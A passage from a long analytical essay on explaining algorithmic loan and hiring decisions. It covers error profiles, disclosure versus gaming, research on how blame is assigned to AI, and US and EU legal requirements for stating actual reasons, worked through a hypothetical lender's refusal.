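- The model's criteria are a loose enough substitute for what the organisation really wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
- The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

The lender has a fair case for secrecy about card use if, as in the unstable-work example, applicants can pay off their cards without becoming any safer to lend to. Its case for secrecy about account history is much weaker, because applicants cannot quickly build up nine years of it. It has no case for hiding its choice of target or the source of its training data, since applicants cannot change either.

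Defenders of trade secrecy argue that firms won't invest in better models if rivals can copy them at once. Cofone and Strandburg accept this for some commercial models, but not where a public body has already paid for the design under a contract. They also point out that trade secrets normally don't last, because rivals can buy a product and take it apart. Rivals can't do this with a credit model, because each applicant sees only one decision, so secrecy may last much longer than the firm needs to recover its investment.

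### A table of mistakes

Cofone and Strandburg would start with an error profile to decide when to demand more disclosure. This is a table of how often the software makes each kind of mistake and about whom. They call a decision positive if it is good for the applicant, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal of someone who would have repaid.

Suppose 1,000 long-standing residents and 1,000 recent arrivals apply to the lender. To keep the arithmetic short, say that every applicant has either both high card use and a short history, with a risk of 26%, or neither, with a risk of 10%. The applicants with both features number 100 among the residents and 400 among the arrivals. If the predictions are accurate for both groups, the lender can expect these results:

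| Result | Residents | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 810 | 540 |
| Approved and defaulted (false positive) | 90 | 60 |
| Refused but would have repaid (false negative) | 74 | 296 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 26 | 104 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 8% | 35% |

Under the proposal, a difference like that between 8% and 35% would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure unless the lender could justify the difference. The lender could not object to publishing the table itself, because the table would not help applicants game the model or competitors copy it.

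In its defence, this lender used the same model and threshold for everyone, its predictions were accurate for both groups, and refusing people with a risk of 26% is cheaper than lending to them. So Cofone and Strandburg go too far when they call differences between groups' error profiles "highly suggestive" of a principal-agent problem. The differences are a good reason to ask questions, which is all their proposal requires.

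A regulator might ask why the lender doesn't buy credit records from abroad. Suppose the records would divide the 400 refused arrivals into 200 with a risk of 6% and 200 with a risk of 46%. Lending to the safer 200 would cost 48 units in defaults, while refusing them costs 188 units in lost customers, so the records are worth 140 units to the lender. If they cost 150, the lender won't buy them, and 188 people who would have repaid go without a loan so that it can save 10 units. That may be an acceptable business decision, but the lender has counted only its own costs, and without the table outsiders would not know to question the decision.

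Sometimes an organisation skews its errors towards one kind because only the other kind gets it into trouble. Cofone and Strandburg cite the crime prediction software PredPol, for which between 99.4% and 99.9% of predictions were false alarms, depending on the crime. They argue that police departments complain when such software misses a crime, whereas the people it wrongly flags have no say. They also suggest looking for inconsistency, such as a lender that already tolerates many loans to people who default but resists disclosure by arguing that gaming would produce a few more.

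The lender cannot observe the false negatives directly, but it could estimate them from its test data, review a sample of refusals more closely, or lend to a random few of the people it would normally refuse. If an organisation said it did not know its error rates, Cofone and Strandburg would count that against it and let policymakers stop it from using the software. This is the most useful part of the proposal for dealing with wilful ignorance, because the organisation would no longer benefit from not knowing.

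They concede that keeping a model of middling accuracy secret is sometimes best for society, because a model that people couldn't game would be too difficult or expensive to build. The lender could then show the details to an auditor and withhold them from applicants.

### Which explanation a regulator should demand

Some economists doubt that regulators should require full explanations. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms, customers who differ from one another, and a policymaker who wants to maximise everyone's welfare. In the model, compulsory full explanation can leave both the firms and their customers worse off, and it may not even guarantee fairness in the explanations. This theoretical result refutes the view that more explanation must always be better, but it does not establish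 that a particular rule for lenders would do harm.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, provide a more practical analysis, with data on actual borrowers. They also start from a principal-agent problem. A lender builds a complex model *f*, and a regulator with somewhat different aims can understand only a simple summary of it. The summary is the weighted sum of a few chosen features, $x_S$, that comes closest to the model's predictions on average:

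$$\mathbf{E}f = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - x_S'\beta)^2\bigr].$$

Here *β* stands for the weights in the summary. The regulator can set these weights, and the lender then complies but builds the rest of the model as it likes. The choice of features becomes very important because the regulator controls only what the summary covers.

Suppose that in the loan model the four combinations of card use and account history are equally common and independent of who applies. High card use then raises the average prediction from 12% to 22%, and a short history raises it from 14% to 20%. If a summary can include only one feature, it will describe the model best by including card use. Blattner and colleagues call this kind of summary "agnostic", and note that many explanation tools are designed to produce one. But a regulator worried about recent arrivals should ask about account history,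 even though it explains less of the model's behaviour. Blattner and colleagues call a summary that addresses such a concern "targeted".

In their example, a regulator fears a recession. A credit line secured on the borrower's home might be a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a recession. A lender that cares about average results will treat it according to its average effect. If the regulator asks only how the model uses past defaults, the lender can keep treating it that way.

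Blattner and colleagues tested these ideas on credit bureau records, using a model with over 500 features trained on more than 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants. An agnostic summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted one reduced it to nearly zero, while the model still predicted risk well. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

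This is limited evidence against readable models, because the simple model here is a linear regression on a few key variables, which is cruder than many models that people can read. In some credit comparisons, readable models do almost as well as opaque ones. Blattner and colleagues also find that a fully transparent model can be best when the lender's aims are very different from the regulator's, or when simplicity reduces accuracy only slightly.

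One weakness of targeting is that the regulator has to know what to worry about. A lender that satisfies a rule about race may still treat another group badly through features that the summary leaves out. The summary also describes the model's average behaviour, so the applicant still needs a re-run of her own case to learn why the lender refused her.

If Chan is right, lenders will seldom produce targeted summaries unless someone requires them to. People who were paid for loan repayment tended to avoid the explanation that a regulator worried about discrimination most needs.

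### Who gets the blame

A manager's wish to know also depends on who will take the blame for a mistake. Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how AI affects this. (They concern whom people blame, which is separate from whether AI leaves a gap in which nobody is truly responsible.)

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The managers then had 20 minutes to check up to five documents with planted errors. The researchers told them, at random, that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three cases.

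In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass reports that labelling the author of a piece of work an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" made no statistically significant difference across the 813 managers with reliable responses. The label mattered only for managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts. When the author was an "AI employee", these managers did about 16% worse at finding errors and more often asked for somebody else to check the work. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. One manager described an AI agent called Kevin and said that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

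Some accounts leave out this limit, including *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, in which Kropp, Bedard and colleagues give the same 9 and 8 points as if they applied to managers in general. If 23% of the 813 were in the affected group, it had only about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The researchers also didn't randomly choose which organisations put AI on their charts, so something else about those workplaces could explain the reaction.

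Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a shift in the opposite direction. In four experiments with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story left unclear which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants held the human between 7 and 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined being that human. In one experiment, people rated their own responsibility at 56 with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one.

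The researchers trace this to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently, so they looked to the human who could have questioned it. Their beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the result.

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things, so both findings could be true. Suppose people would give a tool 10% of the blame for a mistake, an AI employee 20% and a human colleague 40%. Calling the tool an employee would then shift blame from the manager to the AI, while replacing a human colleague with an AI would shift blame back to the remaining human.

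That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wiles and colleagues also compared an AI employee with a human one. In a preliminary draft from March 2026, they report that managers whose organisation charts included AI took less responsibility for the AI employee's work than for the human employee's. This is the reverse of what Nyilasy and colleagues found. The managers were supervising a subordinate, though, and may have felt responsible for a new recruit when they would not for an equal. They had also worked in organisations that give AI a formal role. If people assign blame according to perceived autonomy, a job title might make the AI seem autonomous enough to deserve some. Neither study tests this, and the studies also used different tasks, imagining a scandal at a bank and checking a budget.

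Either pattern could suit a lender that would rather not look into its reasons. If its officers start saying that "Kevin" refused the applicant, perhaps none of them will feel obliged to find out why. If outsiders blame the officer who worked with the model, they may never ask who set the threshold at 20%.

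## When the law demands the actual reasons

A manager may have to find out why the lender refused someone, even if they would rather not know. Several American and European laws entitle a rejected person to reasons, and courts sometimes have to decide whether an organisation acted on the reasons it gave. Some of these rules concern what caused the decision, some concern what the decision-maker had in mind, and some concern only whether the decision is defensible, so a letter explaining a refusal can satisfy one rule and break another.

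### What an American lender has to put in the letter

In the United States, when a lender refuses someone credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to a statement of the specific reasons, either in the refusal letter or on request. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. It also rules out the common answers that the refusal followed from the lender's internal standards or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. So the most exact of the manager's possible replies, "your predicted risk was 26% and our limit is 20%", would not be enough by itself.

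Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". If a credit score led to the refusal, the lender must name factors in that score, and it cannot leave out a principal one just because the applicant would find it odd (the commentary's example is the age of a car). If a person decided, the reasons must come from the facts that person reviewed. If the lender uses both a score and a person, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed.

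So the officer who declined the applicant without opening her file cannot give her other loan as a reason, because he had not reviewed it and the model had no field for it. The lender has to name the features that raised her score. Regulation B is therefore mainly a rule about causes, though for decisions that people make it is close to a rule about motivating reasons. It hardly requires the lender to justify the decision, since the lender need not explain why high card use counts against people or why 20% is a sensible threshold.

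The word "principal" causes more trouble, because the main reason can depend on which comparison the lender chooses. The commentary accepts various methods of picking the principal reasons and describes two. A lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. At this lender, the people who only just passed all have high card use and long histories, and their predicted risk is 18%. Her short history therefore accounts for the whole 8-point gap between her and them, and her card use for none of it. But if nearly all the lender's applicants have neither high card use nor a short history, comparing her with all applicants makes card use the main reason. It accounts for about 10 points and her short history for about 6, as in the earlier SHAP calculation.

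Here the lender can truthfully list both, since changing either would have got her the loan. A lender with 50 features has to leave some out, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. An applicant might then never hear about a feature that made a difference, only because the lender chose the other comparison. The simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov suggest that this could happen often. The regulation does not require the lender to say in the letter which comparison it used.

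The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The circular said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that a model's opacity was no excuse. A footnote added that post hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

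The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's note, counts "multiple" items on AI and refusal notices among the documents withdrawn. But the Act, Regulation B and the commentary's requirement for accurate reasons remain. None has an exception for models that nobody understands, so the circular's main conclusion still seems right. Losing the footnote probably matters more, because the regulation does not mention explanation software and a lender can now argue more easily that a standard SHAP report is good enough.

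### "Actually applied" in European law

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about whether this right includes an explanation of the individual decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how one group argued in 2017 that the right covered only a system's general logic, while Selbst and Powles replied that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required explanation in practice.

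The Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells automated credit assessments, had rated her credit standing as too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information nor properly explained why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing this finding then asked the Court of Justice what the company should do in practice.

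According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, connects these words to the use of her data to obtain "a specific result". A general description of how credit scoring works would not meet this requirement, nor would a description of principles that the company could sensibly have applied but didn't. Handing over the algorithm is not enough either.

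The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender can find this out by re-running the model with different data. It could tell her that it used her card use and the length of her account history, that lower card use would have reduced her predicted risk to 14%, that a longer history would have reduced it to 18%, and that it lends at a predicted risk of up to 20%. This is a better answer than the American letter, which could list both features without telling her that either change alone would have been enough. But the Court said only that such information *could* be appropriate, so some companies will probably leave it out.

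If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Cofone and Strandburg want a similar outside test of secrecy claims.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. On 7 December 2023, the Court had made it harder for a lender to avoid that right by having an officer sign every refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about a woman to a lender that then refused her a loan. The agency would not disclose how it weighted her data, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the duty to explain the score would fall only on the lender, which did not know how the agency had calculated it.

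"Draws strongly" is a test of influence, and the evidence for it was that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. As with the loan officer who always agreed with the prediction, this pattern is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. It is stronger when the lender cannot see the data behind the score, because the officer then has less information to weigh independently of the score.

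Two newer European laws drop the word "solely":

| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The decision is solely automated, which includes a score that others draw strongly on | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, and a human review |
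| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a listed high-risk system | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that loan applicants will have to rely on the directive instead. Article 86 would matter more to a rejected job applicant.

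It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the main duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 might therefore face a dispute over whether it applied yet.

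When the law does apply, many employers will struggle to answer. The "role of the AI system" could mean only its place in the procedure, for example that a recruiter saw a score before reading the CV. If it means how much the score influenced the recruiter, the employer usually won't know unless it has tested what its recruiters decide without seeing a score.

### Can a true explanation be useless?

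Górski doubts that explanations of this kind inform anyone. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" that complies with the law on paper but has no real effect. A bank might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, but the applicant would still not know what to do with the number.

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including SHAP. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. This evidence is limited, since the study had only nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. Still, if people who work on AI law have trouble with these explanations, most loan applicants probably will too.

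Górski argues that lenders should give a justification that states the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. He compares the lender to a judge who consults an expert witness but cannot then simply write that the expert decided. He adds that nobody expects judges to report which of their neurons fired, yet explanation software often offers something similar.

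This is close to Babic and colleagues' argument and has a similar weakness, since a sound justification could cite a fact that nobody had considered. A letter citing such a fact would not meet the Court's "actually applied" requirement. Górski's complaint is fair against lists of weights, but technical methods also produce statements like "with a longer account history, you would have got the loan". An applicant can understand that statement and check the account history in the file.

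The Court's suggestion therefore answers him fairly well, but it doesn't cover whether account history *should* count. European guidance that Górski cites partly covers this, because under it organisations should tell people why they consider each category of data relevant. An applicant could reasonably want both the explanation and the justification, as long as the lender keeps them separate.

### Colorado tries to define influence

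Colorado's new law on automated decisions applies from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, and covers software that "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a loan, a job or a home. To meet that test, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. State officials then had to work out how to tell whether an output meets the test.

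The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards in August for judging whether an output influenced a decision. Both presume influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the decision agreed with it. Under Standard 1, an organisation can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, it can show that the decision-maker reviewed substantial other information that supported the same result, and had the authority and knowledge to decide. Standard 2 also allows an output to count as trivial if other factors played a "significantly larger role".

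Applied to four loan officers who all declined at 26%, the standards would probably work like this:

| What the officer did | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file, recorded a refusal, then saw the score | No influence | No influence |
| Saw the score and never opened the file | Influence | Influence |
| Saw the score, then read the file and agreed with it | Influence, unless other evidence shows independence | Probably no influence |
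| Read the file, could not decide, and let the score settle it | Influence | Arguable |

Standard 2 may misjudge the case of the officer who let the score settle the decision. The score made the difference, but the file took up nearly all his attention and could easily count as the larger factor. Standard 2 also exempts the lender when the score has influenced how an officer reads the file. According to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the department nevertheless chose Standard 2 for the interim draft of 6 October.

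Crenshaw objects even to this version, because the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". It covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software, so in his view it penalises accuracy. He is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. But a presumption only settles who has to produce better evidence, and only the lender can do so. The lender could ask officers to record a decision before they see the score, whereas the applicant cannot find out what they would have decided without it. Crenshaw would look instead at whether the reviewer had authority, understood the subject and examined other information. Those facts show that an officer *could* have decided differently, but not whether the score influenced the decision.

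California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, use a test much like the one he prefers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The lender would therefore be outside the rules if its officer did all this, even if the officer followed the score 200 times out of 200.

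Once Colorado's law applies, a rejected person is entitled to an account of the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the principal reasons given to be specific and accurate. An organisation that could not explain how the software influenced the decision would be in breach. The rules would restore, in Colorado, much of what the CFPB withdrew.

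For a refused loan, the federal letter would count as the statement of reasons if the lender also told the applicant how to use her other rights. One of these is the right to see the data the lender used, including the 26%. If she found that a clerk had typed nine months instead of nine years, the lender would have to correct the figure and decide again, and at 18% it would approve her.

In a comment on the October draft, described in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the researcher Kerry Thornhill asks for a distinction between the factors that generated the software's output and the institution's reasons for acting on it. At the lender, card use and account history are factors behind the output, and the cost of defaults is a reason for acting on it. Thornhill's example is a job applicant with four recorded months of experience where the employer required twelve. An applicant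 told this can dispute the record or the requirement, which they could not do if told only "employment information". These are only proposals, and the state has to adopt final rules before the law takes effect, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### California lets the score come first

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, which covers employers' discipline and dismissal decisions from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) summarises law firms' readings of it. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as personnel records, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot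 corroborate or finds misleading. A dismissed worker gets a notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated its output. Penalties are up to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the law themselves.

The notice describes the cause of the dismissal, while corroboration provides something closer to a justification. Keeping the two separate is honest, but a reviewer who looks for support will often find some. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for slow scanning, and the reviewer finds two old complaints about lateness. A strict reading would require evidence about the scanning, but a careless employer might treat the complaints as enough and dismiss the worker for something unrelated to the score.

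The law also depends heavily on the word "primarily". The San Francisco shop worker's lateness would have been easy to corroborate, but it is harder to say whether Andon Labs relied primarily on its AI manager, which recommended dismissal only after a person had stepped in. Each employer will first have to make this judgement about itself, and it will have less work to do if it decides that it did not rely "primarily" on the software.

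### Reasons that a government agency finds later

Long before machine learning, American administrative law restricted agencies from defending a decision with reasons they supplied later. In the 1940s the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they had bought while the company was reorganising, based on what it took to be established court rulings about managers' duties. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not justify the refusal. The agency's lawyers also defended it by citing the agency's own experience, but the Court would not consider this ground because the agency had not relied on it when it decided.

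The agency then reconsidered, reached the same result based on its experience, and won in 1947. The rule therefore allows the same outcome, but the agency's own officials must make the decision on the new ground before a court will uphold it on that ground.

*Chenery* does not bind private lenders, but it would bind a federal farm-loan agency. If such an agency had refused the applicant and recorded only "predicted risk 26%, limit 20%", it would have to defend the refusal on that basis, by showing that it was reasonable to rely on this model and this limit. Its lawyers could not use the letter about her other loan to justify the refusal. If the court sent the case back, an official could read the letter and make it the actual reason for a new refusal.

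Re-running the model for the court is a harder case. Courts let agencies elaborate on the reasons they first gave but not add new ones. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in 2020 to the government's attempt to end protection from deportation for people brought to the country as children. Re-running the same version of the model seems more like elaboration, since it only clarifies what produced the 26%. A new SHAP report comes closer to adding a reason if someone chose the comparison group after she sued.

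The rule is about the grounds on record, and courts seldom look behind them at what officials were thinking. If an official privately followed the score but wrote a careful opinion about the farm's finances, a court would usually uphold the decision. One exception came in 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, which was to help enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question for some time and had looked for a department to request it. *Chenery* mostly prevents lawyers from replacing the original justification with a better one, and does much less to ensure that the original justification was the motivating reason.

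### Pretext, or giving a false reason

In US employment discrimination cases, courts can examine whether the employer's stated reason was the real one. Under the procedure the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a worker first presents facts that suggest discrimination, for example that the employer rejected a qualified Black applicant and kept looking for other applicants. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its decision. The worker can still win by showing that this reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides discrimination.

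Suppose a manager rejects a job candidate after seeing only a low software score, but writes that the candidate lacked communication skills. He may have wanted to look like an expert, as the German bank's consultants did. If the candidate sues and the logs show that the manager never opened the application, his stated reason is false. The Supreme Court has held that a jury may, but need not, infer discrimination from a false reason. The manager could therefore give the candidate evidence of discrimination to use against the employer by concealing that he followed the software.

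He would be safer telling the truth, "the score was below our limit". Many American courts accept an employer's honest belief even if it was mistaken, so a candidate who proved only that the score was inaccurate would probably not prove pretext. That protects an honest manager, but the claim may also fail when the software was biased and he did not know. The candidate can then try a different claim, called disparate impact, which does not require a bad motive. If using the score excludes one group much more often, the employer has to show that its use is related to the job and necessary for the business.

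An employer that honestly relied on a score may still be liable if somebody skewed the score on purpose. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to an employee's military service made reports against him, and a human resources executive who did not share their motive dismissed him partly because of those reports. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable. A court might reason similarly if a recruiter set up software to mark down older candidates and a manager innocently followed it, but when software has picked up a bias from old data, nobody has skewed the scores on purpose.

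The letter in the loan applicant's file has a close parallel in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995). A newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old secretary, who sued for age discrimination. While preparing for trial, the newspaper learned that she had copied confidential documents, and said it would have dismissed her for that anyway. The Supreme Court held that the copying could not excuse the dismissal, because the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". But such a discovery can still limit the remedy. The worker usually cannot get the job back, and compensation for lost pay normally stops at the date the employer found out.

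Courts also have to deal with decisions that would have been the same without the discriminatory reason. A worker can win a race or sex discrimination case by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it avoids damages but has still broken the law. In an age discrimination case, the worker has to pass the but-for test, which means showing that the decision would have been different if age had played no part. If a manager rejected someone partly because of age, but would have rejected them on the score alone, the employer could therefore win a case that it would lose if the factor had been race.

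## Accountability and the records it needs

An employer that claims it would have rejected someone on the score alone has to prove it in court, which will be hard unless somebody stored the evidence at the time. Most people an organisation turns down never sue, so whether they get an honest explanation depends on whether someone else can demand one and check it.

In a 2007 paper that has become a standard source for the definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. So "the lender is accountable" is incomplete until somebody specifies who answers, to whom, for what, and what could happen to them. A loan officer might answer to a credit manager for reading the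 files, and lose a bonus for not doing so. The lender might answer to a regulator for how it treats applicants in general, and pay a fine. The applicant can question the lender and judge its reply, but she is a forum in Bovens's sense only if her judgement can lead to consequences for the lender, for example because she can complain to an ombudsman.

A person can be responsible for a mistake without having to answer to a forum. A clerk who carelessly typed nine months instead of nine years is responsible even if nobody ever finds the error. Liability is a legal duty to pay or put things right, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as the clerk's employer. Traceability only means that somebody can reconstruct the steps that led to a decision.

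Heilbrunn argues in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (2026) that organisations now offer something close to traceability in place of accountability. In one of the essay's examples, a company rejects a job applicant with the help of AI. The data scientist, software supplier, recruiter, manager and compliance officer can each explain their own part, but nobody can answer for the decision as a whole. Heilbrunn concludes that accountability declines as traceability increases. The examples are hypothetical, so they do not establish that this is happening, and better records need not reduce accountability. But a company could record every step of a decision and still make nobody responsible for the result.

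### Blame that fits nobody, and blame that fits the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have predicted and controlled it. If the machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour, so it seems unfair to blame either for the harm it does. Herbert, the manager who followed a hiring system that he had no way of knowing was biased, is in a similar position.

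This argument is weaker for a lender than for a robot that keeps learning while in use. The lender's model stays the same until analysts retrain it, and they can test it before anyone uses it. They can foresee roughly how many mistakes it will make overall, even though they can't foresee its prediction for each applicant. If the predictions are accurate, 74 of every 100 people refused at a predicted default risk of 26% would have repaid. Whoever set the threshold at 20% accepted that, and can reasonably be required to defend it. Matthias's argument is stronger when the harm comes from a strange rule hidden in an opaque model, although the people who deployed the model also decided how hard to look for such rules.

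Heilbrunn claims more broadly that people can answer for a decision only if they understand it. In another example, a credit officer receives a score based on hundreds of variables, and neither the officer, the branch manager, the data scientists nor the executives fully understand how it came about. But people often answer for things they only partly understand. A finance director signs accounts that hundreds of employees helped to prepare, and answers for whether the checks on them were good enough. An executive could answer for the lender's reliance on its model in much the same way.

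The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, in which somebody does take the blame but had little control over what happened. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the attention went to the operators' and pilots' mistakes. A loan officer who has two minutes per application and whose manager discourages overrides could end up in the same position if a refusal turns out to be discriminatory.

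Operators do sometimes make serious mistakes, though, and even those with little control still have some. An officer who had time to open the file but didn't bother deserves some blame, whoever designed the process. Blame also doesn't always shift towards the person, since some managers in the org-chart experiment shifted it to the AI.

A lender can do much to reduce both problems by deciding in advance who is accountable for each part of the process and giving that person enough time, information and authority to change that part.

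### Some evidence cannot wait for the question

Each claim a manager might make to the applicant needs its own evidence, and the lender cannot collect some of that evidence after she has asked.

The organisation can re-run the model later if it stored the exact version, including the code that turns a raw file into features. The analyst should start by running her record unchanged. If the prediction is no longer 26%, the model or the data has changed, and the analyst cannot use further runs to find out what the model would have predicted on the day.

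The record has to show what the officer looked at, and in what order, and it has to be made as the officer works. Software can log when someone opened a file or saw a score, but not what they thought, so officers need to write down their reasons before they close the application. At that point nobody knows whether the applicant will complain or, if approved, repay the loan. Reasons written later may reflect a complaint or default more than what the officer thought when deciding.

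Better still, officers could record a provisional decision before they see the score. The lender could then compare the decisions made before and after seeing the score for every application. This takes time, because someone has to read every file, and an officer who has committed to a view may be reluctant to change it even when the score is right. Lenders should also log overrides, both approvals above 20% and refusals below it, with the officer's reason and, for approvals, whether the borrower repaid.

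A trial that hides the score from some officers needs planning in advance. It also costs money, though perhaps not much. In the invented trial described earlier, officers declined 60% of applicants when they saw the score and 40% when they did not. Suppose that every applicant had a risk of 26% and that the officers could not tell the good borrowers from the bad. Per 100 applicants, the lender would lose

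$$60 \times 0.74 + 40 \times 1.04 = 86 \text{ units with the score},$$

$$40 \times 0.74 + 60 \times 1.04 = 92 \text{ units without it}.$$

Hiding 100 scores would therefore cost the lender 6 units, as much as one and a half defaults. With only 100 applicants in each half, chance could easily move the measured 20-point difference by 14 points either way, so the lender would want several hundred in each.

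Causal studies of borrowers are much harder and more expensive than any of this, but a lender needs them only if it wants to tell people that high card use makes them default.

### A record of one refusal

Suppose that the officer who dealt with the applicant saw the 26% and declined her without opening her file. A good decision record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Card use | High, from the credit bureau's report |
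| Account history | Short (nine months), typed by branch staff from her form |
| Model | Version 3, stored with its training data and test results |
| Prediction | 26% |
| Threshold | 20%, set by the credit committee because one default costs as much as four lost customers |
| Officer's view before seeing the score | None recorded |
| Documents opened before the decision | None |
| Decision | Declined by the officer, one minute after the score appeared |
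| Grounds written at the time | "Score above limit" |
| Re-runs of version 3, added after she complained | Unchanged record: 26%. Card use not high: 14%. History not short: 18% |

From this record, a manager could truthfully write:

> We declined your loan because our model estimated a 26% risk that you would default, and our limit is 20%. The estimate was this high because our records show high use of your credit card and an account history of only nine months. Lower card use alone would have brought the estimate to 14%, and a longer history alone would have brought it to 18%, both below our limit. These figures describe how our model works and do not mean that paying off your card would make you a safer borrower. A loan officer made the decision from the estimate and did not read the rest of your file. We set the limit at 20% because a default costs us about four times as much as losing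 a good customer. If your account history is wrong, or you have other evidence that you can repay, you can send it to us and a different officer will look at your application.

The letter says that 14% and 18% are below the limit, but it doesn't say that the lender would have approved her, because the re-runs cover only the model. This officer might have opened the file at a lower score and found another reason to refuse. The manager could promise more if the lender automatically approved everyone at or below 20%. The letter also doesn't mention her other loan, because nobody had read about it.

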